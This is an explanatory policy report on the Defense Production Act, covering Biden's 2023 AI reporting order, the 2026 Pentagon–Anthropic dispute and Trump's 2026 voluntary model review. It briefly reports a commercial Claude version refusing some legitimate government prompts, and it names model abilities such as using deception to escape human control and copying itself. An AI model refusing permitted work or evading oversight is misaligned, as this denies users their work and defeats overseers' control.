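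Agencies have relied heavily on grants, which pay companies to build but do not guarantee that anyone will buy what they make. GAO found only one Title III loan between 2018 and 2024, for $410 million to a maker of vaccines and medicines. Purchase commitments would address the lack of buyers that closed the swab factory, but the Hudson Institute found that agencies have seldom used them outside Operation Warp Speed.

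The Hudson Institute, which wants a stronger Defense Production Act, found no comprehensive study of whether the Act's subsidies have strengthened the defense industry. The Defense Department monitors some projects for up to five years after they end, and had chosen at least 18 for this by November 2024. Without similar monitoring of the rest, Congress cannot tell how many of the factories it paid for are still producing.

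## The 2023 order that made AI developers report to the government

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a wide-ranging order on artificial intelligence (AI). In section 4.2, he used the Defense Production Act to make companies tell the government about their most powerful AI models. He relied on the Act's power to demand information rather than its powers over contracts and subsidies.

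The Commerce Department sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed requiring quarterly reports that September. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department finalized its proposal. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act allowed these requirements, and no court settled the question.

### Who had to report and on what

Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) directed the commerce secretary to impose the reporting requirements within 90 days, by January 28, 2024. Companies did not have to report until the secretary did so.

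The first duty applied to companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. An AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts during training. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters, is trained on broad data mostly without human labels, and works on a wide range of tasks. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

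The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and using deception to escape human control. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous uses. This makes sense because someone who stole the model might be able to remove the safeguards.

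Developers had to report three kinds of information:

- **Training:** what they were training or planned to train, and how they protected the work from sophisticated attackers.
- **Weights:** who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.
- **Tests:** the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for flaws or dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response.

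The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, was supposed to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any red-team tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. The interim wording did not clearly require companies to run such tests, so a company that had run none apparently had no results to report. Commerce could still have inferred from the missing results that the company had not run the tests.

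The second duty covered anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, meaning a group of connected machines that can train AI. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power. The duty applied to individuals and organizations as well as companies, including cloud providers that rented out their machines but trained no models themselves.

### Working through the thresholds

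The definition alone would have been hard to apply before a model was trained, because nobody can be sure at that stage what the model will be able to do. Biden therefore set interim thresholds based on computing power, which a company can estimate beforehand. The commerce secretary could replace them and was supposed to update them regularly.

| What a company had to report | Interim threshold |
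|---|---|
| A model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in one data center with links faster than 100 gigabits per second |

An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. If an AI chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second during training, it performs about 3.5×10^19 a day. Reaching 10^26 would take about 2.9 million chip-days, which is 96 days on 30,000 chips or 29 days on 100,000.

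If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, 2.9 million chip-days cost about $139 million. At that assumed price, the main threshold excluded nearly all universities and small companies.

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower. Reaching it would take about 2,900 chip-days on the same chips, or 29 days on 100 of them, and cost roughly $139,000. A well-funded university laboratory could do that. Such a model might have far fewer parameters than the tens of billions specified in the order's definition, but the interim threshold covered "any model" trained with that much computing power. Commerce would have had to decide which wording applied.

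The cluster threshold is harder to pin down because it uses a chip's theoretical maximum speed, and one chip can have several. Chips work faster when they use less precise numbers. Some can also use a technique called sparsity, which skips calculations involving zeros and can double the advertised speed. The order did not specify which figure to use, and the number of chips a cluster needs to reach the threshold depends heavily on that choice:

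| Assumed maximum operations per second per chip | Chips needed to reach 10^20 |
|---|---|
| 1×10^15 | 100,000 |
| 2×10^15 | 50,000 |
| 4×10^15 | 25,000 |

The owner of 60,000 chips would have nothing to report on the first assumption but would have to report on the other two.

The model and cluster thresholds also do not match. If the chips in the training example have a maximum speed of 10^15 operations per second and achieve 40 percent of it, a cluster of 30,000 could train a reportable model in just over three months, even though it has less than a third of the computing power that would make the cluster itself reportable. Commerce would still have learned about the model, but a company that used such a cluster only for other work would not have had to disclose it.

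Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger. A developer with better training methods could build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations, which is a good reason to update the thresholds regularly.

In September 2024, Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters (Federal Register, 2024). It also said the main training threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". The order therefore mostly covered models that companies had not yet finished or started.

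### The January survey

On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, Commerce sent its survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. That day, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at a Stanford University event that the survey would require companies to tell the government whenever they trained a new large language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots. She overstated the requirement, because the order's main threshold excluded almost every such model then in existence.

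Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that agencies had used the Act to "compel" developers to report vital information, especially safety test results. Only a weekend had passed since Commerce issued the survey, so the government had probably received few answers.

Unlike Trump's first ventilator order, Biden's order led to a demand on particular companies by his deadline, but the public learned little about it. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) noted in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a paper for the Institute for Law & AI, that as of July 2024 Commerce had still not published a rule or any details of the reporting requirements. Commerce gave the survey's date when it proposed its rule that September.

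### The proposed quarterly reports

Biden had asked for information "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not provide. On September 9, 2024, Commerce proposed a permanent reporting system. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office in charge, called the January survey a "pilot" in its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

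Under the proposal, a company would notify the bureau every quarter of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months. Take a company that decides in March to start a large training run on August 1. The reports would work like this:

1. By April 15, the company emails the bureau that it plans the run.
2. The bureau sends questions about the training, the weights, the safety tests and related risks. The company has 30 days to answer.
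3. If the answers are incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct them. If the bureau needs something clarified, the company has seven days to reply.
4. The company reports again each quarter. If it has no more large runs or clusters, it must confirm this for seven quarters before it can stop.

The government would learn of this run three and a half months before it began. Each quarterly notice covers the next six months, so a company that planned far enough ahead would always give at least about three months' notice. But the proposal did not require the company to wait for permission.

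The proposal also changed the cluster threshold by raising the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second, excluding sparsity and dropping the requirement that the machines be in one data center. It still did not specify the numerical precision of the calculations, so a chip could have more than one maximum speed. Commerce planned a separate survey for biological models.

Commerce's proposal listed "other information" about safety, reliability or national security risks among the things Biden's order required companies to report, but the order contains no such category. The proposal also allowed the bureau to ask about subjects not on its list. Some flexibility is useful when a technology changes quickly, but a company could not tell from the rule what it might eventually have to disclose.

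Commerce estimated that the companies would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or eight weeks of full-time work for one person. The estimate may be too low, since engineers, security staff and lawyers would want to check such sensitive answers. But even ten times as many hours would require fewer than two full-time employees at each company, which is little for a company that can spend over $100 million on a training run.

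The public had until October 11 to comment. Trump, who had promised to repeal Biden's order, took office 101 days later and revoked it the same day. Commerce had not issued a final rule, so the quarterly reports never became mandatory.

Commerce took more than seven months to get from the survey to a proposed rule, and that delay may have mattered more than the time after the proposal. If Commerce had published the proposal in the spring, it might have finished the rule before the election. Trump could still have undone a final rule, but agencies usually have to propose a repeal and take public comments first, which is slower than revoking an executive order.

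### What the government received

Commerce wrote in its proposal that it had used the January survey to collect information that responded to the order's requirements. A year after Biden signed the order, the White House listed the reporting of safety and security test results among the administration's accomplishments. Neither statement included the companies' names, the number that had answered or any test results.

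Much of this secrecy comes from Section 705 of the Act, which bars officials from publishing information that a company has asked them to keep confidential, unless the president finds that withholding it would harm the national defense. An official who willfully violates this ban faces the same criminal penalties as a company that willfully refuses to answer. Commerce promised to treat everything companies submitted under the new rule as confidential.

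There were good reasons for secrecy. A report on how a company stores its weights would help anyone trying to steal them, and a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could itself be dangerous. Companies would probably also have answered more frankly if they knew competitors would not see their answers.

Still, Commerce could have published more without breaching confidentiality. It could have disclosed how many companies it surveyed, since that number did not come from the companies. It had published assessments of whole industries before, including one on AI in 1994 and one on communications technology in 2022. It could have published a similar report on how many developers tested for particular dangers, or how often they found serious problems. With only a few respondents, officials would have had to be careful, because even an average might reveal one company's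 answer.

The secrecy makes it hard to judge whether the survey was useful. Officials may have learned of weak security or dangerous capabilities, or they may have learned little that the companies had not already shared voluntarily. The administration did not publicly identify any decision that the answers changed.

### What section 705 allows

Biden's order cited the Defense Production Act but no particular section of it. The Commerce Department later relied on section 705, as Bullock and colleagues had expected. That section appears in the U.S. Code under the heading *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, and two of its sentences matter most.

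The first provision lets the president obtain information from any person as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or the administration" of the Act. The second, which Congress added in 2003, makes clear that this power covers "industry studies" of whether American industry can support the national defense.

#### The broad reading

According to Commerce and Bullock and colleagues, these words are broad enough to cover the AI reports. Commerce said that makers of military aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI models and would need more powerful ones to stay competitive. It argued that the government therefore had to know how many companies could build such models, whether the models were reliable and whether an enemy could sabotage them. The government could then decide whether to encourage development or invest in protection.

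Bullock and colleagues also cite a precedent from 2018, when Commerce used section 705 to assess the suppliers of the C-17, a military transport plane. More than ten pages of its report covered the suppliers' physical and cyber security. Asking an AI developer how it protects its model weights is similar.

Some critics objected that AI was not a national emergency, but section 705 does not require one. Others said the Act was meant to promote production, not restrict it. Bullock and colleagues answer that safety testing is a normal part of making a sophisticated product. The order also didn't restrict production, since a company could report a training run and go ahead with it.

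#### The narrow reading

Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbying groups questioned the order's legality. Mehra (2025) makes the most detailed legal argument against it in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. Mehra accepts that section 705 is broadly worded but argues that the president may use it only to serve the Act's main purpose, which is to make sure that goods and services critical to national defense are available. In Mehra's view, AI was not in short supply, and the reports seemed designed to help the government write future regulations.

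The first sentence supports this argument by tying the power to the Act's "enforcement" or "administration". If Commerce had collected the reports only to prepare a general AI safety law, it would have struggled to explain how that helped it administer the Act.

A remark by a Commerce official lends the argument some support. Thea Kendler, who oversaw the bureau's export work, told senators in July 2024 that the Act allowed the bureau to send companies "highly confidential and bespoke surveys" that informed its use of export controls, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security* (2026). Kendler was describing the bureau's surveys in general, and information can serve two purposes. But export controls rest on a different law, so a challenger could have asked which purpose came first.

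Mehra is less convincing about what Biden ordered. The brief says the reporting duty rested on vague concerns about ethics, transparency and bias, but Biden discussed those in the order's opening sections on purpose and principles. The reporting duty is in Section 4.2, which covers biological weapons, software attacks, theft of model weights and models that copy themselves, and cites national defense and critical infrastructure. These subjects are much closer to the Act's definition of national defense.

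The 2003 sentence also counts against the narrow reading. Mehra quotes it but relies mainly on the first sentence. Congress explicitly allowed studies of what American industry can do for national defense, whether or not the government has decided to place a rated order or pay a subsidy. Such a study would be far less useful if officials could begin it only after a shortage appeared.

#### How the order fits the words

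The broad reading is probably better overall, but it does not support every question equally well. The government had the strongest case for asking about the number of developers and the size and location of their computing clusters, because these directly measure industrial capacity. Questions about security and reliability were also fairly defensible, since the military cannot depend on a model that breaks easily or that an enemy can manipulate.

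The tests for biological weapons were harder to justify under the 2003 sentence, which concerns what industry can do for national defense, because they measured what a terrorist might do with a model. Commerce argued that it needed the results to decide whether to invest in countermeasures. A court might well have accepted this extra step in the argument, since the Act's definition of national defense also includes homeland security.

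The weakest part was the open-ended category of "other information". Section 705 requires the government to define an inquiry's scope and purpose before using the power, and to make sure that no responsible agency can already provide adequate data. Commerce could easily have met the second condition, since no agency was likely to have complete data on companies' private training plans. The department would have found it harder to define the scope and purpose of questions it had not yet thought of.

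The quarterly schedule was also unusual. Bullock and colleagues, who think the order was probably lawful, note that earlier surveys recorded an industry's condition at a single point in time. The section allows the government to require "reports" and does not limit how often, but a permanent reporting system is not obviously a study. The January survey therefore had a stronger legal basis than the September proposal.

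The critics can also cite a 1992 statement by President George H. W. Bush, though it is weak support. He said that collecting such data from companies in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. But a president's remark does not bind courts, and Congress explicitly approved industry studies in 2003.

#### What each side would have had to show

As of July 2024, Bullock and colleagues knew of no lawsuit over the reporting demand. Trump later revoked the order, which removed the main reason to sue. A company could have challenged the demand in court, or refused to answer and defended itself if the government tried to enforce it. A company that willfully refused could have been prosecuted, and one that defied a court order to comply with a subpoena could have been punished for contempt.

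The company would have had to show that the questions went beyond both administering the Act and studying the industrial base, or that Commerce had skipped one of the section's preconditions. To defend the whole system, the government would have had to connect each category of questions to a purpose the Act recognizes. A general claim that AI affects national security might not have been enough. Mehra cites *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court decision that required a clear connection ("nexus") between a presidential order and the purposes of the law behind it.

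Mehra adds that an AI order would need to address specific, identifiable threats and tangible defense needs. These limits would be sensible, but they come mostly from how past presidents used the Act, and section 705 does not contain them. Mehra's list of acceptable measures includes requiring developers to evaluate and train their models to counter cyberattacks. That would intrude more on a company than asking for its test results, and section 705 covers only information.

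A challenger might also have used the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to find that Congress gave an agency a power of extraordinary economic and political significance without saying so clearly. Mehra suggests that compliance could be expensive and delay new products, but gives no cost estimate. At an assumed $500 an hour, Commerce's 5,000 hours would cost all the companies together $2.5 million a year. Even many times that amount would be small for a major questions case. The doctrine would be a much greater threat to a rule requiring companies to get a license to train a model.

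### Why Biden did not wait for an emergency

Section 4.2 shows how much easier section 705 was to use than some other powers. Biden could tell Commerce to require reports from developers within 90 days, without citing any emergency. He also wanted American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines, but for that he relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. He gave Commerce the same 90 days just to propose regulations for the cloud companies.

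The reports also needed no special appropriation, whereas subsidies for masks had to wait until Congress provided money. Commerce already had an office that surveyed industries and a 2012 delegation of the section 705 power. It also had a general clearance for its survey paperwork, which it planned to use for the quarterly reports.

Biden also did not need a new AI law, which Congress showed little sign of passing. According to Mehra, members had introduced more than 120 AI bills by early 2025, but Congress had enacted only a handful. A president who wanted information from developers quickly had good reason to look for an existing power.

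The companies had also made it easier for Biden to act. In July 2023, seven of them, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the White House they would test models before release, share information about risks and protect model weights. Eight more companies made similar promises that September. The order made part of these promises a legal duty, which would also apply to developers who had promised nothing. A company that had already agreed to share safety information had little reason to fight a confidential survey, especially since a lawsuit might have drawn attention to its test results.

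The government was sensible to ask for this information before a crisis, when it would have been most useful. In 2020, officials had to find out where masks and gloves came from while hospitals were running out of them. If an AI model had caused serious harm in 2024, Commerce would at least have had a list of the main developers, some of their test results and the locations of the largest computing clusters.

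But section 705 did not let the government act on what it learned. If a company had reported in April that it would train a dangerous model in August, Commerce could have used the section to ask more questions but not to delay the training. Bullock and colleagues consider whether the government could use Title I to make unlicensed developers work on something else first, and call this unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely. Title I, which the government threatened to use against Anthropic in 2026, is a much stronger power than section 705, which Biden chose.

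Biden's use of an executive order also made the reports easy to end. Trump needed no vote in Congress, and no public comment period because Commerce had not finished its rule. He left the underlying power in place, so Commerce could still survey AI developers under section 705 and the 2012 delegation, although the government's 2026 system for reviewing AI models, under Executive Order 14409, is voluntary.

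It is less clear how long that power would last if Congress let the Act expire. Section 705 allows the president to demand information for two years after the Act is no longer in effect, but the Act's expiry provision also covers section 705 itself. In written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in 2024, Kendler treated the survey power as expiring with the rest of the Act. If Commerce sent a survey during a lapse, a company could cite that testimony as a reason not to answer.

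## The 2026 threat against Anthropic and the voluntary review of AI models

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude. He wanted the military to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow two such uses. The threat probably rested on Title I, which lets the government force a company to accept contracts. With AI companies, Biden had used only the Act's power to demand information.

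Hegseth never issued an order under the Act. He excluded Anthropic from military supply chains under other laws, and federal courts have so far struck down one exclusion and upheld another. In June, President Trump created a voluntary system for reviewing new AI models. Ten days later, his administration used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

### The two refusals

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use for the military had always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission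 for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth told the department to put wording similar to "all lawful uses" in every AI contract.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a separate reason for each refusal in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote that current models are not reliable enough for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human involved. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defense, and said Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable.

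Amodei objected partly to surveillance that the law already allows, so a promise to use Claude lawfully would not have addressed that concern. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life.

The Pentagon seems to have objected less to these particular limits than to a company setting them. Hegseth told Amodei that he would not let any company dictate the terms on which the Pentagon makes operational decisions, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, later told the court that the company's leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic in real time to ask permission for exceptions.

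Pentagon officials also said that Anthropic had questioned Claude's use in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei denied that the company had raised concerns about the raid with Palantir, the contractor that supplied Claude for it. Before the government acted against Anthropic, he also confirmed to the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the raid.

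A military has good reason not to want to phone a supplier during an emergency, but the two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts to Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a delivered model. If the Pentagon had ignored the limits and Anthropic had found out, the company could have complained of a breach of contract, but it could not have stopped an operation.

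### The ultimatum and the deadline

Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military and its contractors. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

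The Pentagon had a practical reason to consider compulsion, because Claude was the only AI model in its classified systems. "We need them and we need them now," a defense official told Axios before the meeting.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. He also offered to help the military move to another supplier and to keep Claude available for as long as that took.

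Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, he instructed every federal agency in a post to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He warned that he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if the company did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it.

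Neither post cited the Act, and no rated order or allocation followed. The California court's August ruling details the government's actions against Anthropic but mentions the Act only as something Hegseth had threatened or proposed to use. Trump also did not take the preliminary step of invoking the Act, which he had taken for ventilators before any company received an order.

Trump's warning about the phase-out could have included the Act, a natural way to force a departing supplier to keep working. He did not need it, because Amodei had already offered to continue the work.

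The negotiations continued after the deadline. On March 3, Hegseth signed the formal designation. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letter the same day.

### The supply chain designation in court

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws that let the government exclude suppliers who might compromise its systems. Because a different court reviews decisions under each law, Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9.

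In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and misused a law aimed at adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

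On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, taking a view closer to Thayer's. The majority read the second law, from 2018, to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law requires deliberate subversion and does not cover a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

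Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. On November 20, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the second designation stands.

### Priority access to Claude

No court has tested whether the Act would have let Hegseth carry out his threat. The answer depends on what he would have demanded, and accounts of that differ. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that people familiar with the meeting described a plan to use the software even without Anthropic's agreement. A senior defense official told Axios that the idea was to make Anthropic adapt the model itself, without any safeguards.

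Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, published the most detailed analysis the day after the meeting. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between the possible demands. He later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, so the points he concedes to the government deserve particular attention.

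The simplest demand would be for priority. If Anthropic's servers were full, a rated order would require the company to process the military's requests first and make its commercial customers wait. Section 101(a) plainly allows this, and agencies already use ratings to buy software and computer services.

Anthropic would have had few arguments against such an order, but it could have insisted on its usual terms, which the Commerce Department's regulation protects. The Pentagon would have received priority over other customers for the same product, with the same two limits. That would have gained it almost nothing, because it already had Claude.

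### The same model without the contractual limits

Hegseth most likely wanted the existing model on different terms. The government's simplest argument would be that the contract terms are not part of the product. Claude would have the same weights and abilities whether or not the buyer had promised to avoid certain uses, so Anthropic would only be filling an order for something it already makes.

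Anthropic would answer that its limits are part of the service it sells, and that it offers nobody a version without them. By comparison, a manufacturer might sell pumps only to customers who agree not to use them for jet fuel, because it has not tested them for that. A rated order can put the Air Force first in line for those pumps, but it is much less clear that the order can also remove the condition. Anthropic could cite the regulation's protection for regular terms of sale, and its exception for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed".

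The regulation protects companies less than it seems to, because the Commerce Department can direct a company to accept an order anyway. The government could also avoid the argument about products by using its allocation power. Section 101(a) lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as seem necessary or appropriate for national defense. If Claude is a service, that wording arguably lets the government set the conditions on which the military receives it.

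There is little precedent for reading the words that way. James Baker, a former chief judge of the top military appeals court, has documented that the government has barely used its allocation power since the Korean War. Rozenshtein quotes him describing the broad language as the sort that executive branch lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". FEMA's 2020 rule on mask exports was one of the few recent allocations, but it controlled where masks went and did not change a seller's conditions on how customers could use them.

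Hegseth could not easily have made an allocation by himself, because the 2012 delegation presumably leaves AI services to the Commerce Department. He would have needed that department's help or a new order from Trump. Either would probably have been easy to get, but needing one made his threat slightly less immediate.

Anthropic might also have questioned whether the government needed Claude at all, since Hegseth had told the company he had many other vendors. That argument would probably fail, because the section depends on what the president "deems" necessary or appropriate, and courts rarely second-guess such judgments about military equipment. The company would have had a better chance on domestic surveillance, which is less obviously connected to national defense than weapons are, although the Act's definition of that term includes homeland security.

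Charlie Bullock, who also analyzed the 2023 reporting order, thought neither side's case was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the allocation language is broad enough to favor the government somewhat, and that seems right. Anthropic's best chance would have been to persuade a court that Congress never meant a power over scarce goods to override a supplier's terms when nothing was scarce.

### A retrained model

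Changing the contract might not have given the military everything it wanted, because a model can refuse a request even if the contract permits it. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The Pentagon used special versions that permitted more, but it might still have wanted Anthropic to train out any remaining tendency to refuse.

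The government's best textual argument for this demand is that retraining Claude could count as "development" of a critical technology item, which the Act includes in its definition of services. The government could also cite its own past practice. FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the position that the Act can force companies to accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily make. Trump's 2020 order to GM rested on a similar idea, but GM had already agreed to build ventilators and had no reason to challenge the order.

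Baker disagrees with the agencies and argues that if Congress had intended to make companies supply unfamiliar products, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law", and it is not. The regulation on items a company does not supply supports his view, since a retrained Claude looks much more like a new product than the same Claude under a new contract.

The major questions doctrine would also help Anthropic. Critics had suggested using it against the required 2023 reports, which put a small burden on companies. Forcing a company to redesign its main product is a much larger claim of power, and the Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The government would reply that Congress wrote the Act specifically to let presidents direct private companies. That reply is strong when an order demands priority for existing goods, and weaker the further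 an order goes beyond that.

#### The comparison with Apple

In 2015 and 2016, the FBI tried to make Apple write custom software to unlock iPhones. It relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders to support their other powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, writing that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer".

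The government would have had a stronger legal position against Anthropic than against Apple, because the Defense Production Act expressly allows the president to compel companies to perform contracts, while the All Writs Act mainly fills gaps in court procedure. But in both cases, officials wanted a company to build something that defeated a protection it had designed. A judge troubled by that in Apple's case might also look for a narrow reading of the Defense Production Act.

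Anthropic could also have made a First Amendment argument. If choosing how to train a model is a form of expression, an order to train a model not to refuse certain uses might compel the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some choices about what an algorithm shows people are protected speech, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. A court could reasonably treat a military model as equipment and reject the argument.

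A defense consultant suggested to Axios that Anthropic could argue the Act covers commercially available products, while Claude was already tailored to sensitive government work. That argument is weak because the Pentagon puts ratings on all its procurement contracts, including those for missiles and aircraft that no civilian can buy.

#### An unwilling developer

Anthropic would probably have had the better legal case against forced retraining. The demand also made little practical sense. Title I does not cover employment contracts, so the government could not have stopped Anthropic's engineers from quitting if it had ordered the company to retrain Claude. The Pentagon would also have had to rely on a model retrained by an unwilling company. A few days later, the Pentagon justified the designation partly by saying that Anthropic might secretly change how its models behaved.

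If Hegseth had issued an order, Anthropic could have refused and risked prosecution. Bullock thought the company would more likely comply under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. A court might therefore have answered some of these questions by early March.

### What the threat achieved

A company may give in to a threat even if it expects to win in court. Litigation is expensive, customers dislike uncertainty, and executives may not want to test a law with criminal penalties. Baker has written that officials can sometimes get what they want through consultation merely because a power is available to them. Rozenshtein made the same point about Hegseth, arguing that he only needed Anthropic to believe him.

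By that standard, the threat failed. Amodei rejected the Pentagon's terms two days after the meeting, while an order under the Act was still possible. Contract talks continued until at least March 4, and Anthropic may have made concessions in the later drafts. But by then it faced Trump's ban and the designation, so any concessions would be hard to attribute to the Act.

The threat of designation made the threat of an order under the Act less believable. To fear both, Anthropic had to think that the Pentagon could not do without Claude and yet was willing to throw it out. The designation was also far more dangerous for the company. Under a rated order, Anthropic would have kept a paying customer, whereas it told the California court that the full set of exclusions could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

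An order would also have been risky for the Pentagon. On the day of the deadline, Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) warned that a "massive legal fight" with Anthropic, a $380 billion company, could set back the military's adoption of AI. The Pentagon was also gaining alternatives to Anthropic. Elon Musk's xAI had recently agreed to put its model in classified systems, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement. Both companies had been negotiating before the ultimatum, so the threat to Anthropic cannot have been the main reason they agreed.

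The threat later hurt the government in court. Lin pointed out that using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security only days before Hegseth called it a danger. She took this and Michael's friendly email as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. The inference is fair but not conclusive, since a military can need a product and still distrust the company that makes it, and that combination might be a reason to want control over the product.

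If the Washington ruling survives, the Pentagon may have less use for the Act in future disputes of this kind. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will know that refusing the defense secretary's terms can lead to a designation. The Pentagon can make that threat without taking a position on whether a retrained model is a new product.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump took a much gentler approach to AI developers in the order he signed on June 2, 2026. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that he had planned to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it, saying he did not like "certain aspects". His former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives had reportedly called him about it. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported that the unsigned draft would have asked developers to submit models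 90 days ahead. The final order reduced this to 30 days.

Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies had 60 days to set up a review that works roughly like this:

1. The government develops classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
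2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of helping operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defenses.

Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on September 1. It could let the government test the model from August 2, 30 days before those partners get access. The public release could come later still, giving the partners time to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers had it.

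Every step is optional for the developer. Trump wrote that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The order cites the president's general authority under "the Constitution and the laws" and does not mention the Defense Production Act.

### How it differs from the 2023 order

| | Biden's order of 2023, section 4.2 | Trump's order of 2026, section 3 |
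|---|---|---|
| Duty | Developers had to report | Developers may take part |
| Scope | Models and computing clusters above set levels of computing power | Models above a threshold of hacking ability |
| What the government gets | Information about training, security and safety tests | Access to the model |
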